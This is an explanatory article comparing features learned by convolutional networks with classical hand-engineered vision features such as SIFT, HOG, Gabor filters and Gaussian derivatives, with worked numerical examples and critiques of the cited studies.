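# Learned convolutional features compared with hand-engineered computer vision features

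## The classical vision pipeline and the convolutional network

In computer vision, a feature is a measurement that a program takes from an image to recognise what is in it, such as how sharply the brightness changes at a point or which way the stripes run in a small patch. Until about 2012, people chose the formulas for most of these measurements. The best-known hand-engineered features are SIFT (Scale-Invariant Feature Transform), which finds distinctive points and describes each by histograms of gradient direction, and HOG (Histograms of Oriented Gradients), which computes similar histograms over a grid covering the whole image. The measurements a convolutional neural network takes are called learned features because training sets the numbers in its formulas.

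Torralba, Isola and Freeman argue in *Foundations of Computer Vision* that today's methods have deep roots in the older ones, though the names have changed. They began the textbook in 2010, before the switch to learned features, and finished it more than ten years later. The extent of the resemblance depends on which stage of the older systems one compares and what one counts as a match.

### Images, filters and gradients

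A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) uses this format throughout. A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue.

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. Convolution slides the filter over the image, and at each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Here is a 3×3 filter with two patches of image it might land on:

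```
   filter          edge patch          flat patch
 -1   0   1       10   10  200        90   90   90
 -1   0   1       10   10  200        90   90   90
 -1   0   1       10   10  200        90   90   90
```

On the edge patch, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the three rows together give 570. On the flat patch, the positive and negative weights cancel and the result is 0. A patch with the bright column on the left would give −570. The filter thus measures how fast brightness rises from left to right. Filters with other weights detect other patterns. In a one-dimensional example from MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), the filter (−1, +1, −1) runs along the row 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 and gives a positive output only at the 1 between two zeros.

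Strictly speaking, convolution flips the filter before sliding it. Networks leave out the flip, so they compute cross-correlation, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech. The difference matters when someone copies a classical filter into a network by hand, but not when training sets the weights, because training can learn the flipped filter instead.

Rotating the example filter by 90 degrees gives a second filter, which measures how brightness changes from top to bottom. The two outputs, g<sub>x</sub> and g<sub>y</sub>, make up the brightness gradient. Its magnitude is √(g<sub>x</sub>² + g<sub>y</sub>²), and its direction is the angle of the vector (g<sub>x</sub>, g<sub>y</sub>), which points across the edge towards the brighter side. For the edge patch, the magnitude is 570 and the angle is 0. Doubling every pixel value doubles the magnitude but does not change the angle, and adding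 a constant to every pixel changes neither. Designers relied heavily on gradient direction largely because it is stable under such changes in lighting. They also used other filters, such as the Gabor filter, a sine wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, which responds to edges or stripes of one orientation and width.

### The classical pipeline

Recognition systems of the period had two parts. A fixed program turned the image into a list of numbers, and a trainable classifier turned the list into a label. In a set of slides, LeCun (2010) split the fixed part into a filter bank, a non-linearity and spatial pooling, and described the SIFT and HOG systems in those terms. The whole process can be split slightly more finely into six stages.

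The classical pipeline first filters the image to get a gradient at every pixel. It then sorts the gradients by orientation into a few bins, with each pixel adding its gradient's magnitude to the matching bin. Next it pools, summing each bin over a small square of pixels, so that an edge can move slightly without changing the totals. It normalises the resulting histogram by dividing it by the overall strength of the gradients nearby, so that a patch gives similar values in shadow and in sunlight. The result is a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises one patch. An encoding step then merges the thousands of descriptors from an image into a single list. The simplest way is to match each descriptor to the nearest entry in a vocabulary of typical patches ("visual words") and count the matches for each entry; Fisher vectors are a richer version of the same idea. Finally, a classifier, often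 a linear one, scores each category with a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. HOG systems usually skip the encoding and pass the grid of histograms straight to the classifier.

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) varied each stage of the HOG computation and tested how well it detected people in photographs. They found that good results needed fine-scale gradients, fine orientation bins, rather coarse spatial pooling and careful contrast normalisation in overlapping blocks.

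Classical vision systems were only partly hand-engineered, because data shaped their later stages. The University of Oxford's entry to the 2012 ImageNet contest, which ImageNet describes with the results, is typical. The team computed SIFT descriptors and colour statistics densely over each image. They used a mixture of 1,024 Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) as the vocabulary, encoded the descriptors as Fisher vectors of about 135,000 numbers, and trained a linear classifier for each category. The clusters and classifiers came from data, but people had fixed the descriptor formulas in advance, and the system had no way to change the filters or bins when it got the final label wrong.

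### The layers of a convolutional network

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) lists four basic layers in a classical convolutional network: convolution, a non-linearity, normalisation and pooling. The running example here is AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and is described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012).

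A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position, producing one map of responses per filter. A filter together with its map is called a unit, or channel. First-layer filters are applied to pixels, and later filters are applied to the maps from the layer below, so each later filter is a stack of small grids, one for each incoming channel. In AlexNet's second layer, each filter is 5×5 and 48 channels deep.

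The non-linearity in AlexNet is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. The response of 570 to the edge patch passes through unchanged, and the −570 from its mirror image becomes 0. A unit with a ReLU therefore responds only to dark-to-light edges, and a network needs a second unit with the opposite weights to detect light-to-dark ones. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose the ReLU because it speeds up training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped function tanh.

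Pooling combines neighbouring responses from the same map. If a 2×2 window holds the responses 570, 0, 0 and 0, the maximum is 570 and the average is 142.5, whichever corner the edge is in. AlexNet takes the maximum over 3×3 windows spaced two positions apart, so the windows overlap.

Normalisation scales a response down when others around it are strong. AlexNet's version replaces the response a<sub>i</sub> of channel i with

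b<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ a<sub>j</sub>²)<sup>0.75</sup>

where the sum runs over five adjacent channels at the same position. The resemblance to HOG is looser than the shared word suggests, since HOG normalises over neighbouring positions in the image and AlexNet over neighbouring channels, whose order is arbitrary.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The gradient here is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, not a change in image brightness. The weights start out as small random numbers. The network classifies a batch of labelled images, and a loss function L measures how wrong the outputs are. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to find how a small change in each weight w would change the loss. Each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the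 step size, and the process repeats with the next batch. AlexNet was trained in batches of 128 images and went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

| Stage | Classical method | Learned from data in the classical system? | Candidate counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Gradient or Gabor filters | No | First convolution layer |
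| Bin by orientation | Each gradient votes for the bin of its angle | No | ReLU after a bank of oriented filters, one channel per orientation |
| Pool | Sum of votes over a small square | No | Average or maximum pooling |
| Normalise | Division by gradient strength nearby | No | Normalisation layer |
| Encode | Visual words or Fisher vectors | Often, usually without labels | Later convolution layers, then pooling over the image |
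| Classify | Linear classifier | Yes, from labels | Fully connected layers at the end |

Some of these matches come from human design rather than training. People chose pooling and normalisation for AlexNet, as they did for HOG, and both designs draw on older ideas. Hadji and Wildes trace convolution, rectification, pooling and a form of normalisation back to the Neocognitron, Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 network, which borrowed its layout from studies of the visual cortex. If a network blurs position because its designer added a pooling layer, that is not evidence that training discovered pooling. This argument does not apply to the weights, which are set by training.

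### From LeNet-5 to ImageNet 2012

Long before AlexNet, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) made the case for learning the feature extractor as well as the classifier in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a paper on handwriting recognition. They argued that when features are designed by hand and only the classifier is learned, accuracy depends largely on whether the designer can think of the right features, and the designer must start over for each new problem. Hand-made features had been necessary when classifiers could handle only short lists of numbers and easily separable classes. By the late 1990s, cheap fast computers, large databases and stronger learning methods had removed that limit.

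LeCun and his co-authors held that no learning method succeeds without some prior knowledge of the task. They built that knowledge into the network's wiring instead of its features: each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood, all positions share the same weights, and averaging layers reduce the resolution. The first layer of their network, LeNet-5, has 122,304 connections but only 156 trainable numbers, because it applies the same six 5×5 filters, each with an added constant, at every position. LeNet-5 also reverses the classical division of labour in one place: training set its filters, while its designers drew the target patterns for the output units by hand, as 7×12 pictures of the characters.

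The decisive test on photographs was the ImageNet contest, which gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Its main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of the five labels a system may offer is right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains that systems are allowed five labels because each photograph carries only one label but may show several objects. A photograph labelled "strawberry", for example, may also contain an apple.

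Systems built on SIFT and similar descriptors won the ImageNet challenge in 2010 and 2011, with errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet won with an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo system that combined Fisher vectors from SIFT and three other descriptors, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's 15.3% result used extra training images. With only the supplied data, averaging the predictions of five networks gave an error of 16.4%, and a single network reached 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up. AlexNet did better than the runner-up on nearly all categories, according to an analysis by ImageNet (2013).

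The contest compared whole systems, so it cannot show which stage gained most from learning. AlexNet also used a new training technique, dropout, which sets the output of each unit in two of the fully connected layers to zero with probability one half each time a training image is presented. Without dropout, the network overfitted substantially. The number of trained weights does not explain the gap between AlexNet and Oxford's entry. Oxford's 1,000 linear classifiers each took at least 135,000 numbers as input, so they must have had at least 135 million weights in total, against AlexNet's 60 million. By the layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues give, the five convolution layers that replaced SIFT account for only about 2.3 million of AlexNet's weights. Adjustments to single stages of AlexNet changed its score by much less than the gap between the two entries: normalisation lowered the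 top-5 error by 1.2 points and overlapping the pooling windows by 0.3.

By 2014, almost every entrant in the ImageNet competition had switched to convolutional networks. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, won the classification task that year. It was a deeper network from Google that runs filters of several sizes side by side, and researchers have since studied its early layers unit by unit. ConvNeXt, published in 2022 by researchers at Facebook AI Research and Berkeley, is a convolutional network in which each 7×7 filter operates on a single channel, so one can inspect these filters as spatial patterns even deep in the network.

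### Five questions in one

In a prologue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The complaint had some merit, since six years after AlexNet, Hadji and Wildes still listed "exactly what has been learned?" among the field's main concerns. One way to make that concern precise is to ask whether a network reproduces a given classical stage, but this question can mean at least five things, and answering one of them settles little about the rest.

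1. *Can a network express the stage?* Here it is enough to write down, by hand, weights with which standard layers compute it. The 3×3 filter above is already a valid convolution kernel, so for gradient filtering the answer is plainly yes. A construction of this kind gives no reason to think that training ends up at those weights.

2. *Do the learned weights look like the classical filter?* One can judge by eye, or fit a formula to the weights and measure the error. Krizhevsky and his co-authors found first-layer filters tuned to particular orientations and frequencies, along with blobs of colour. In deeper layers the comparison is harder, because the weights there apply to other channels and not to pixels.

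3. *Do units respond like it?* The test is to feed both the same images, for example edges at every angle, and compare the outputs. A deep unit can act as an edge detector although none of its own filters looks like one. It may also respond to something quite different that the test images happened to leave out.

4. *Do both keep the same information?* The pair (g<sub>x</sub>, g<sub>y</sub>) and the pair of magnitude and angle look nothing alike as numbers, yet each can be worked out from the other. Researchers often approach this question by inversion, reconstructing an image from a descriptor or from a layer's responses to see what has survived.

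5. *Can one replace the other?* A substitution test swaps a learned part for a fixed one, or the reverse, and measures the change in performance. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, put a network's convolution layers where SIFT used to be, kept the Fisher vectors, and got the best accuracy then known on many datasets. They also cite the opposite exchange, in which SIFT and Fisher vectors feed a network's fully connected layers, with similar results on one object recognition benchmark. Success in such a test is weaker evidence of sameness than it may look, because the stages after the swap usually get fresh training and can adapt to whatever they receive.

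## First-layer filters and Gabor filters

The first layer is the easiest place to compare learned weights with a classical filter, because one can display each filter as a small image. In a trained network, many of these images show a few alternating light and dark parallel stripes that fade towards the border. Gabor filters look much the same, and several research groups have measured the similarity.

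### The Gabor formula

In a Gabor filter, the wave supplies the stripes and the bell-shaped envelope confines them to a small area. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the weight at pixel (i, j), counted from the centre of the filter, as

w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = i cos θ + j sin θ, while v = j cos θ − i sin θ.

The orientation θ rotates the axes so that u is the distance across the stripes and v is the distance along them. The wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from the middle of one light stripe to the middle of the next. The width σ is the standard deviation of the envelope across the stripes. The aspect ratio γ stretches the envelope along the stripes, and with γ = 0.5 the filter is twice as long as it is wide. The phase φ shifts the wave without moving the envelope.

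Take a wavelength of 6 pixels, a width of 2.5 and a phase of 0, and move outwards from the centre across the stripes. At the centre the envelope and the cosine both equal 1, so the weight is 1. At a distance of 1.5 pixels, a quarter of a wavelength, the cosine is 0 and so is the weight. At 3 pixels the cosine has reached −1 while the envelope has dropped to exp(−9/12.5) ≈ 0.49, which gives −0.49. The first row below lists the weights at whole pixels, and the second row repeats the calculation with a phase of −90 degrees:

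```
distance u      -4     -3     -2     -1      0      1      2      3      4
phase 0       -0.14  -0.49  -0.36   0.46   1.00   0.46  -0.36  -0.49  -0.14
phase -90°     0.24   0.00  -0.63  -0.80   0.00   0.80   0.63   0.00  -0.24
```

With phase 0, the filter is symmetric and responds best to a light bar about three pixels wide on a dark background. With phase −90 degrees, it responds to an edge that gets brighter from left to right, and its middle weights are a wider, smoother version of the row −1, 0, 1 in the simple gradient filter.

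### Filter banks and the visual cortex

One Gabor filter measures one orientation at one scale, so classical systems used a bank of them. *GaborNet* (2019) follows an older recipe that starts at a frequency of π/2 radians per pixel and repeatedly divides by √2, which gives wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3, 16 pixels and so on. The orientations are usually equally spaced. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sarwar, Panda and Roy, 2017) uses six filters at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. Orientations of 180 degrees or more are redundant, because a symmetric filter looks the same after half a turn and an antisymmetric one only changes sign. Five wavelengths at six orientations would make 30 filters for each phase.

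A filter with a narrow envelope locates a pattern precisely but responds to a wide range of wavelengths and orientations. Widening the envelope narrows that range but makes the location less precise. The physicist Dennis Gabor studied this trade-off for signals in a 1946 theory of communication and found that a wave under a Gaussian envelope gives the best compromise. John Daugman later extended the result to two dimensions, where the trade-off is between position, orientation and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per unit of distance).

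Daugman and others also proposed that simple cells in the brain act as such filters. These neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a bar or edge of a particular orientation in one small part of the visual field. Jones and Palmer (1987) tested the idea on recordings from cats by finding the best-fitting Gabor function for every simple cell. The remaining differences between the fits and the recordings had no spatial structure and were statistically indistinguishable from random error. *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) reported good fits for 70 cells in macaque monkeys, although many of the cells had receptive fields closer to round blobs than to stripes. However, according to Mély and Serre, Gaussian derivatives also fit simple cells very well, so the recordings do not single out Gabor's formula.

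### What trained first layers contain

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, which it applies at every fourth pixel. Each filter is 11×11 pixels and three colour channels deep, so it has 363 weights that training could have set to any value. A greyscale Gabor filter has only eight adjustable numbers, even counting its amplitude and the position of its centre along with the five parameters above.

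Krizhevsky and his co-authors split their network over two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. In the first layer, which learned striped filters and coloured blobs, the 48 filters on one processor largely ignored colour, while the 48 on the other were mostly specific to particular colours. This specialisation appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor got the colour filters could change. The researchers attribute it to the restricted connections between the two halves. A network's wiring can therefore affect how its filters are grouped, even when the training images are the same.

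InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, also consists mostly of Gabor-like units, which respond to edges and stripes, and colour-contrast units, which respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue against yellow. Researchers who catalogued the network's early layers found the same two kinds of unit in the first layer of every vision model they looked at. InceptionV1's filters are messy, though, and their weights only roughly follow the clean patterns seen in other models. The researchers guess that the error signal reached the early layers only weakly during training, because the network predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that make deep networks much easier to train. They say they have no way of knowing whether this is the cause.

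Learned first-layer filters differ most plainly from a classical Gabor bank in their use of colour, since the usual Gabor filter measures only brightness. Mély and Serre describe an extension to colour in which models of colour-sensitive cells apply the positive part of a Gabor function to one colour channel and the negative part to an opposing one, such as red and green. These units are only weakly selective for orientation, and a second stage of Gabor filtering is needed to find edges between the two colours. A first-layer filter in a network can compare colours and detect the edge between them in one step, because it has a separate grid of weights for red, green and blue. If the red grid is positive on the left and negative on the right, and the green grid is the reverse, the filter responds to a red area with a green one to its right.

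*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) visually compares AlexNet's original filters with those of a version whose first layer could learn only Gabor functions. Both sets have blobs, oriented edges and bars of various sizes, and both resemble a filter bank designed by hand by Leung and Malik. But each constrained filter works on a single channel, so the comparison covers shape but not colour.

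### Why the filters come in opposite pairs

In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor-like filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. In the Gabor formula, negating a filter is the same as shifting its phase by 180 degrees. A classical bank doesn't need the second filter, because a linear filter's negative outputs already carry the same information, so an output of −570 from one filter implies 570 from the other.

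A network with ReLUs loses that information. Suppose stripes with a wavelength of 6 pixels slide past the phase-0 filter from the example. Its response varies as cos(2πd/6), where d is the distance the stripes have moved. The response is negative for half of all positions, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the same output as if there were no stripes. The opposite filter is active at exactly those positions. The next layer can add the two outputs to build a unit that still responds when the stripes move or when light and dark are swapped. Both outputs are still zero at two points in each cycle, and a pair with a phase of ±90 degrees fills these gaps.

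The pairing therefore results mostly from the non-linearity chosen for the network. The pairing also means that the layer has fewer distinct patterns than learned filters, at least by the standards of a classical filter bank.

### How well Gabor functions fit

A learned filter's resemblance to a Gabor filter can be measured by finding the Gabor parameters that fit it best and calculating the remaining error. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) did this in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, using a network trained on greyscale versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Its main filter layer had 64 filters of 7×7 pixels. For the 48 filters that fitted best, the mean correlation between the weights and the fitted Gabor function was 92.61%. Squaring this correlation shows that a Gabor function accounts for about 86% of the variation in a typical filter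 of this group.

The average excludes the remaining 16 filters, a quarter of the layer. Some of them had more complicated shapes that resembled neither a Gabor function nor a round blob. The network's design also favoured a good result, because Bertoni and his co-authors had put a single 11×11 filter in front of the layer to imitate the cells that process signals between the eye and the cortex. This filter learned a round pattern with a centre and an opposing surround. When they removed it, blob-like filters appeared among the oriented ones.

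The 48 filters were spread fairly evenly across orientations, much as in a designed bank, but not across scales. Most had high frequencies and so responded to thin boundaries, while only a few responded to broad ones. A designer who wanted to treat all scales alike would not choose this distribution, but it may suit CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels across.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, fitted a Gabor-like function with a circular envelope to the filters of three networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet's first layer, the median root-mean-square error, which measures the typical difference between a learned weight and the fitted one, was below 0.04, and 95% of the filters had errors below 0.15. For comparison, they added noise to a perfect filter and found that noise of about 6% of the range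 of its weights produced an error of 0.04. Since the error grows in proportion to the noise, an error of 0.15 corresponds to noise of more than 20%. The typical filter therefore fits the function closely, but some filters fit it poorly.

Most of the filters that fit worst, with errors of around 0.1 and above, were flat or had no visible structure. Hadji and Wildes attributed these to a failure of learning. That is plausible for a flat filter, which does little more than measure average brightness. But excluding as a failure every filter that does not fit makes it hard to refute the claim that networks learn Gabor filters.

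The fits were worse in the first layer of ResNet50 and worst in that of VGG16. Hadji and Wildes suggest that filter size may be the reason, since AlexNet has the largest first-layer filters of the three and VGG16 the smallest, at 3×3. In the worked example, cutting the phase-0 filter down to its three middle weights leaves 0.46, 1, 0.46, which is a small blob with no stripes. The same cut reduces the phase −90 filter to −0.80, 0, 0.80, which is the ordinary gradient filter multiplied by a constant. A 3×3 filter can detect edges, but it is too small to contain the fading stripes that distinguish a Gabor filter from other edge detectors. Fitting so few weights is also a weak test, because a Gabor function with eight adjustable numbers can come close to many sets of nine weights.

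*Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) enlarged the first-layer filters of VGG-16 and the smaller ResNet-20 from 3×3 to 7×7 before fitting Gabor functions to them. It then replaced the learned filters with their Gabor fits and resumed ordinary training with every weight free to change. The ResNet-20 filters shown as examples hardly changed. Gabor shapes therefore seem to be stable under training, though the filters would also have changed little if the error signal reaching the first layer was weak.

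### Similar filters without labels

All these networks learned Gabor-like filters from training on category labels. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained very similar filters from photographs without labels or any recognition task. This is a reason to doubt that the networks learn such filters because they help to tell objects apart.

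They modelled each small patch of an image, I(x, y), as a sum of basis functions B<sub>i</sub>(x, y), which are small pictures shared by all patches, each multiplied by a coefficient a<sub>i</sub> that differs from patch to patch. The program looked for basis functions and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ a<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub>(x, y)]² + c · Σ S(a<sub>i</sub>/s)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty for using many coefficients at once, weighted by c and with s as a scaling constant. They used log(1 + x²) for S, and two other functions gave similar results. With s = 1, the penalty is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two coefficients of 1, but log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total energy. The penalty thus favours a sparse code, which describes each patch with a few strongly active basis functions and leaves the rest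 near zero.

Olshausen and Field trained on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, filtered to even out the strength of the different frequencies. They started with 192 random basis functions. For each 16×16 patch, the program found the best coefficients with the basis functions held fixed, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the basis functions slightly to lower E. The basis functions settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all of them had become small striped patterns, each confined to one part of the patch and tuned to one orientation and scale. Because a basis function describes how to build a patch rather than how a coefficient responds to one, Olshausen and Field also mapped each coefficient's response to single spots of light. The maps looked much like the basis functions.

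Control experiments help to show where the stripes come from. The same program learned single pixels when it was trained on artificial images made of a few random pixels. It learned gratings from images made of a few gratings that filled the whole patch, and Gabor functions from images made of Gabor functions. The method recovers whatever sparse parts the images have, and in photographs of the natural world these parts include short oriented edges.

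Sparseness was essential to the result. Principal components analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive field of any known cell. A few of the first components were oriented, but the same ones appeared when Olshausen and Field randomised the phases of the images' frequencies, which destroys edges. Orientation alone is therefore poor evidence that a filter reflects the edges in its training images.

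Later work on unlabelled data supports the same conclusion. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reports Gabor fits to the filters of a model that learns how probable different inputs are. In the examples shown, the differences between filter and fit are barely distinguishable from zero. These fits look closer than those for classification networks, although the studies share no common measure. The match is not perfect even without labels. In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013), Gabor basis functions tuned to natural images reconstructed images less well than basis functions learned without the Gabor restriction. Ringach found that the filters from sparse coding have more stripes than the receptive fields he measured in monkeys, and lack the blob-like, weakly oriented types.

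The resemblance between first-layer filters and Gabor filters reflects the structure of natural images more than the requirements of recognition. Engineers, evolution and gradient descent all produced oriented filters because natural images are full of edges. This convergence does not show that recognition requires such filters.

### Images or convolution

Hadji and Wildes dispute the explanation based on natural images and offer one based on the mathematics of convolution. If the input to a convolution is an endless wave, called an eigenfunction of convolution, the output is a wave of the same frequency, changed only in strength and phase. A network's filters are too small to hold an endless wave, but multiplying the wave by a window gives something very like a Gabor filter. Hadji and Wildes argue that these windowed waves are the natural way for any convolutional network to represent its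 input, whatever the images contain. As evidence, they cite a 1986 network by Linsker that developed oriented filters even though its input was random noise.

Linsker's result is hard to reconcile with the view that natural images alone explain Gabor-like filters. The argument from eigenfunctions also has a gap. All convolution filters, including flat and structureless ones, share the same eigenfunctions, so this property alone cannot determine which filters training will produce. Hadji and Wildes fill the gap by assuming that training pushes the filters to cover as much of the input as possible. Olshausen and Field's program used no convolution. It worked on separate patches, and it learned Gabor-like patterns from photographs and single pixels from images that consisted of single pixels. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the effect, and in that experiment the content of the images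 determined the result.

Vision transformers also have learned filters in their first layer, which turn each square patch of an image into a list of numbers. This is equivalent to a convolution in which the filter moves by a whole patch at a time, so neighbouring positions do not overlap. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) shows the patch filters of several such networks by their first 16 principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation among the filters. The components look qualitatively different between networks trained with DeiT III, which uses labels, and DINOv2, which does not. The training method can therefore visibly affect even the first layer. However, each principal component is a mixture of many filters, so these pictures cannot show whether any single patch filter is a Gabor filter.

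Gabor filters are also still used as a fixed first step. When Sarwar and colleagues replaced a network's learned first layer with six Gabor filters, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by only 0.62 percentage points. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) reports that putting a Gabor stage in front of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, made the accuracy of classifiers trained on its intermediate layers peak earlier in the network.

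## Spatial filters in deeper layers and Gaussian derivatives

Many filters in a network's first layer resemble Gabor filters. In the deeper layers of an ordinary network, the small grids of weights that make up each filter rarely resemble familiar patterns. ConvNeXt and some other newer networks use one grid per channel, and most of these grids resemble another classical design, the Gaussian blur and its derivatives.

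### Scale-space theory

Scale-space theory represents an image as a family of increasingly blurred copies, so that a program can look for structures of different sizes, such as a leaf or a whole tree. The theory derives the blur from axioms, or requirements, that it must meet. The blur must be linear and work the same way at every position, which makes it a convolution. It must not favour any direction. Blurring twice must have the same effect as blurring once by a larger amount, and blurring must not create detail that the original lacked.

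The last requirement rules out some obvious choices, such as replacing each pixel with the plain average of itself and its two neighbours:

```
original row              3     3     3     9     0     6     6     6
plain average of three          3     5     4     5     4     6
weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4           3    4.5   5.25  3.75  4.5    6
```

The original row has one peak (9) and one dip (0), but the plain average has two of each. The third row, which uses a rough approximation to a Gaussian, keeps one peak and one dip. In two dimensions even a Gaussian can occasionally split a peak, so the axiom there requires only that no peak rises and no dip deepens as the blur increases.

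Only the Gaussian satisfies all these requirements:

g(x, y; σ) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

Here σ is the width of the blur in pixels. The squares of the widths add, so a blur with σ = 3 followed by one with σ = 4 equals a single blur with σ = 5. Taizo Iijima published a derivation of this kind in Japan in 1962, and Jan Koenderink published another in 1984.

Derivatives enter because edges are places where brightness changes quickly. Differentiating a blurred image gives the same result as convolving the original with the derivative of the Gaussian, so one filter can do both jobs. The first derivative in the horizontal direction and the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in both directions, are

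g<sub>x</sub> = −(x/σ²) · g

∇²g = ((x² + y² − 2σ²)/σ⁴) · g

The first derivative has a positive and a negative lobe side by side and responds to vertical edges, much like a Gabor filter with only two stripes. The Laplacian has a negative centre and a positive ring, and it responds to spots. If L is the blurred image and s = σ², then L satisfies the heat equation, ∂L/∂s = ½∇²L. Subtracting one blurred image from a slightly more blurred one therefore gives approximately a multiple of the Laplacian. A filter that does this is called a difference of Gaussians.

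Lindeberg (2013), in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, based the axioms on symmetries of the environment, such as how an object's image grows as the object approaches. In *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2021), he reported that the resulting filters closely resemble the receptive fields of cells in the retina and primary visual cortex. Because these derivations concern the first stage of vision, whose input is an image of the world, they give no reason to expect the same filters ten layers into a network.

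### Depthwise-separable convolution

An ordinary convolution layer filters in space and mixes channels in a single step. Output channel i is

Y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> K<sub>ij</sub> ∗ X<sub>j</sub>

where X<sub>j</sub> is input channel j and K<sub>ij</sub> is a separate k×k grid for each pair of channels. A depthwise-separable convolution splits the work in two. The depthwise step applies one grid K<sub>j</sub> to each input channel. The pointwise step then forms weighted sums of the results at each position, without looking at neighbouring positions:

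Y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> · (K<sub>j</sub> ∗ X<sub>j</sub>)

An ordinary convolutional layer with k×k filters and C input and output channels has k²C² weights, while a depthwise separable layer has k²C + C². With 7×7 filters and 384 channels, the ordinary layer has 7,225,344 weights and the separable layer has 166,272.

A ConvNeXt block begins with a 7×7 depthwise convolution. The block's remaining operations work at one position at a time, so the 7×7 filters do all of its spatial filtering. A filter's weights describe only what it does to its own input. For example, a horizontal derivative filter in the fifteenth block measures how a feature map changes from left to right, and that map may already represent something far more complicated than brightness.

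*Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) reports that the grids of ordinary networks also have some order. Within one filter of VGG-19, Inception v2 or ResNet-50, the grids for different input channels tend to be scaled copies of a shared "blueprint". Splitting the layer in two builds in a pattern that ordinary training already partly produces.

### Clusters of kernels at every depth

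Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million trained 5×5 depthwise kernels and over a million 7×7 ones. They subtracted the mean from each kernel and scaled it to unit length, so that the kernels differed only in shape. For each size they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuilds the kernel from that number. Feeding evenly spaced numbers into the rebuilding half produced a continuous series of patterns.

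The researchers labelled the most prominent patterns by eye. For the 7×7 kernels, they labelled ten: a difference of Gaussians with a positive centre, its first derivatives in two directions, a second derivative, a cross, and the negatives of these five. They counted a 7×7 kernel as classified if its cosine dissimilarity from some pattern in the series was below 0.3. This classified over 90% of the kernels in ConvNeXt and over 95% of those in ConvNeXtV2, a later version. Kernels with recognisable shapes appeared in every layer, including the deepest.

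The threshold is lenient, because a dissimilarity of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, at which the pattern accounts for only about half of the variation in the kernel's weights. The percentages also include the crosses, which make up nearly all the common patterns in ConvNeXtV2's last layer and are not Gaussian derivatives. Babaiee and her co-authors do not know the formula for the crosses. The sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian ridge approximates them, but the learned crosses have a stronger centre.

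Other architectures fit less well, with 69–81% of kernels classified in HorNet, 55–84% in MogaNet and about 57% in ConvMixer. Babaiee and colleagues say that more accurate models generally had more classifiable kernels, but their figures often show the opposite within a model family. With standard ImageNet training, the share fell from 97% in the Tiny version of ConvNeXtV2 to 82% in the more accurate Huge version. It also fell with size in HorNet.

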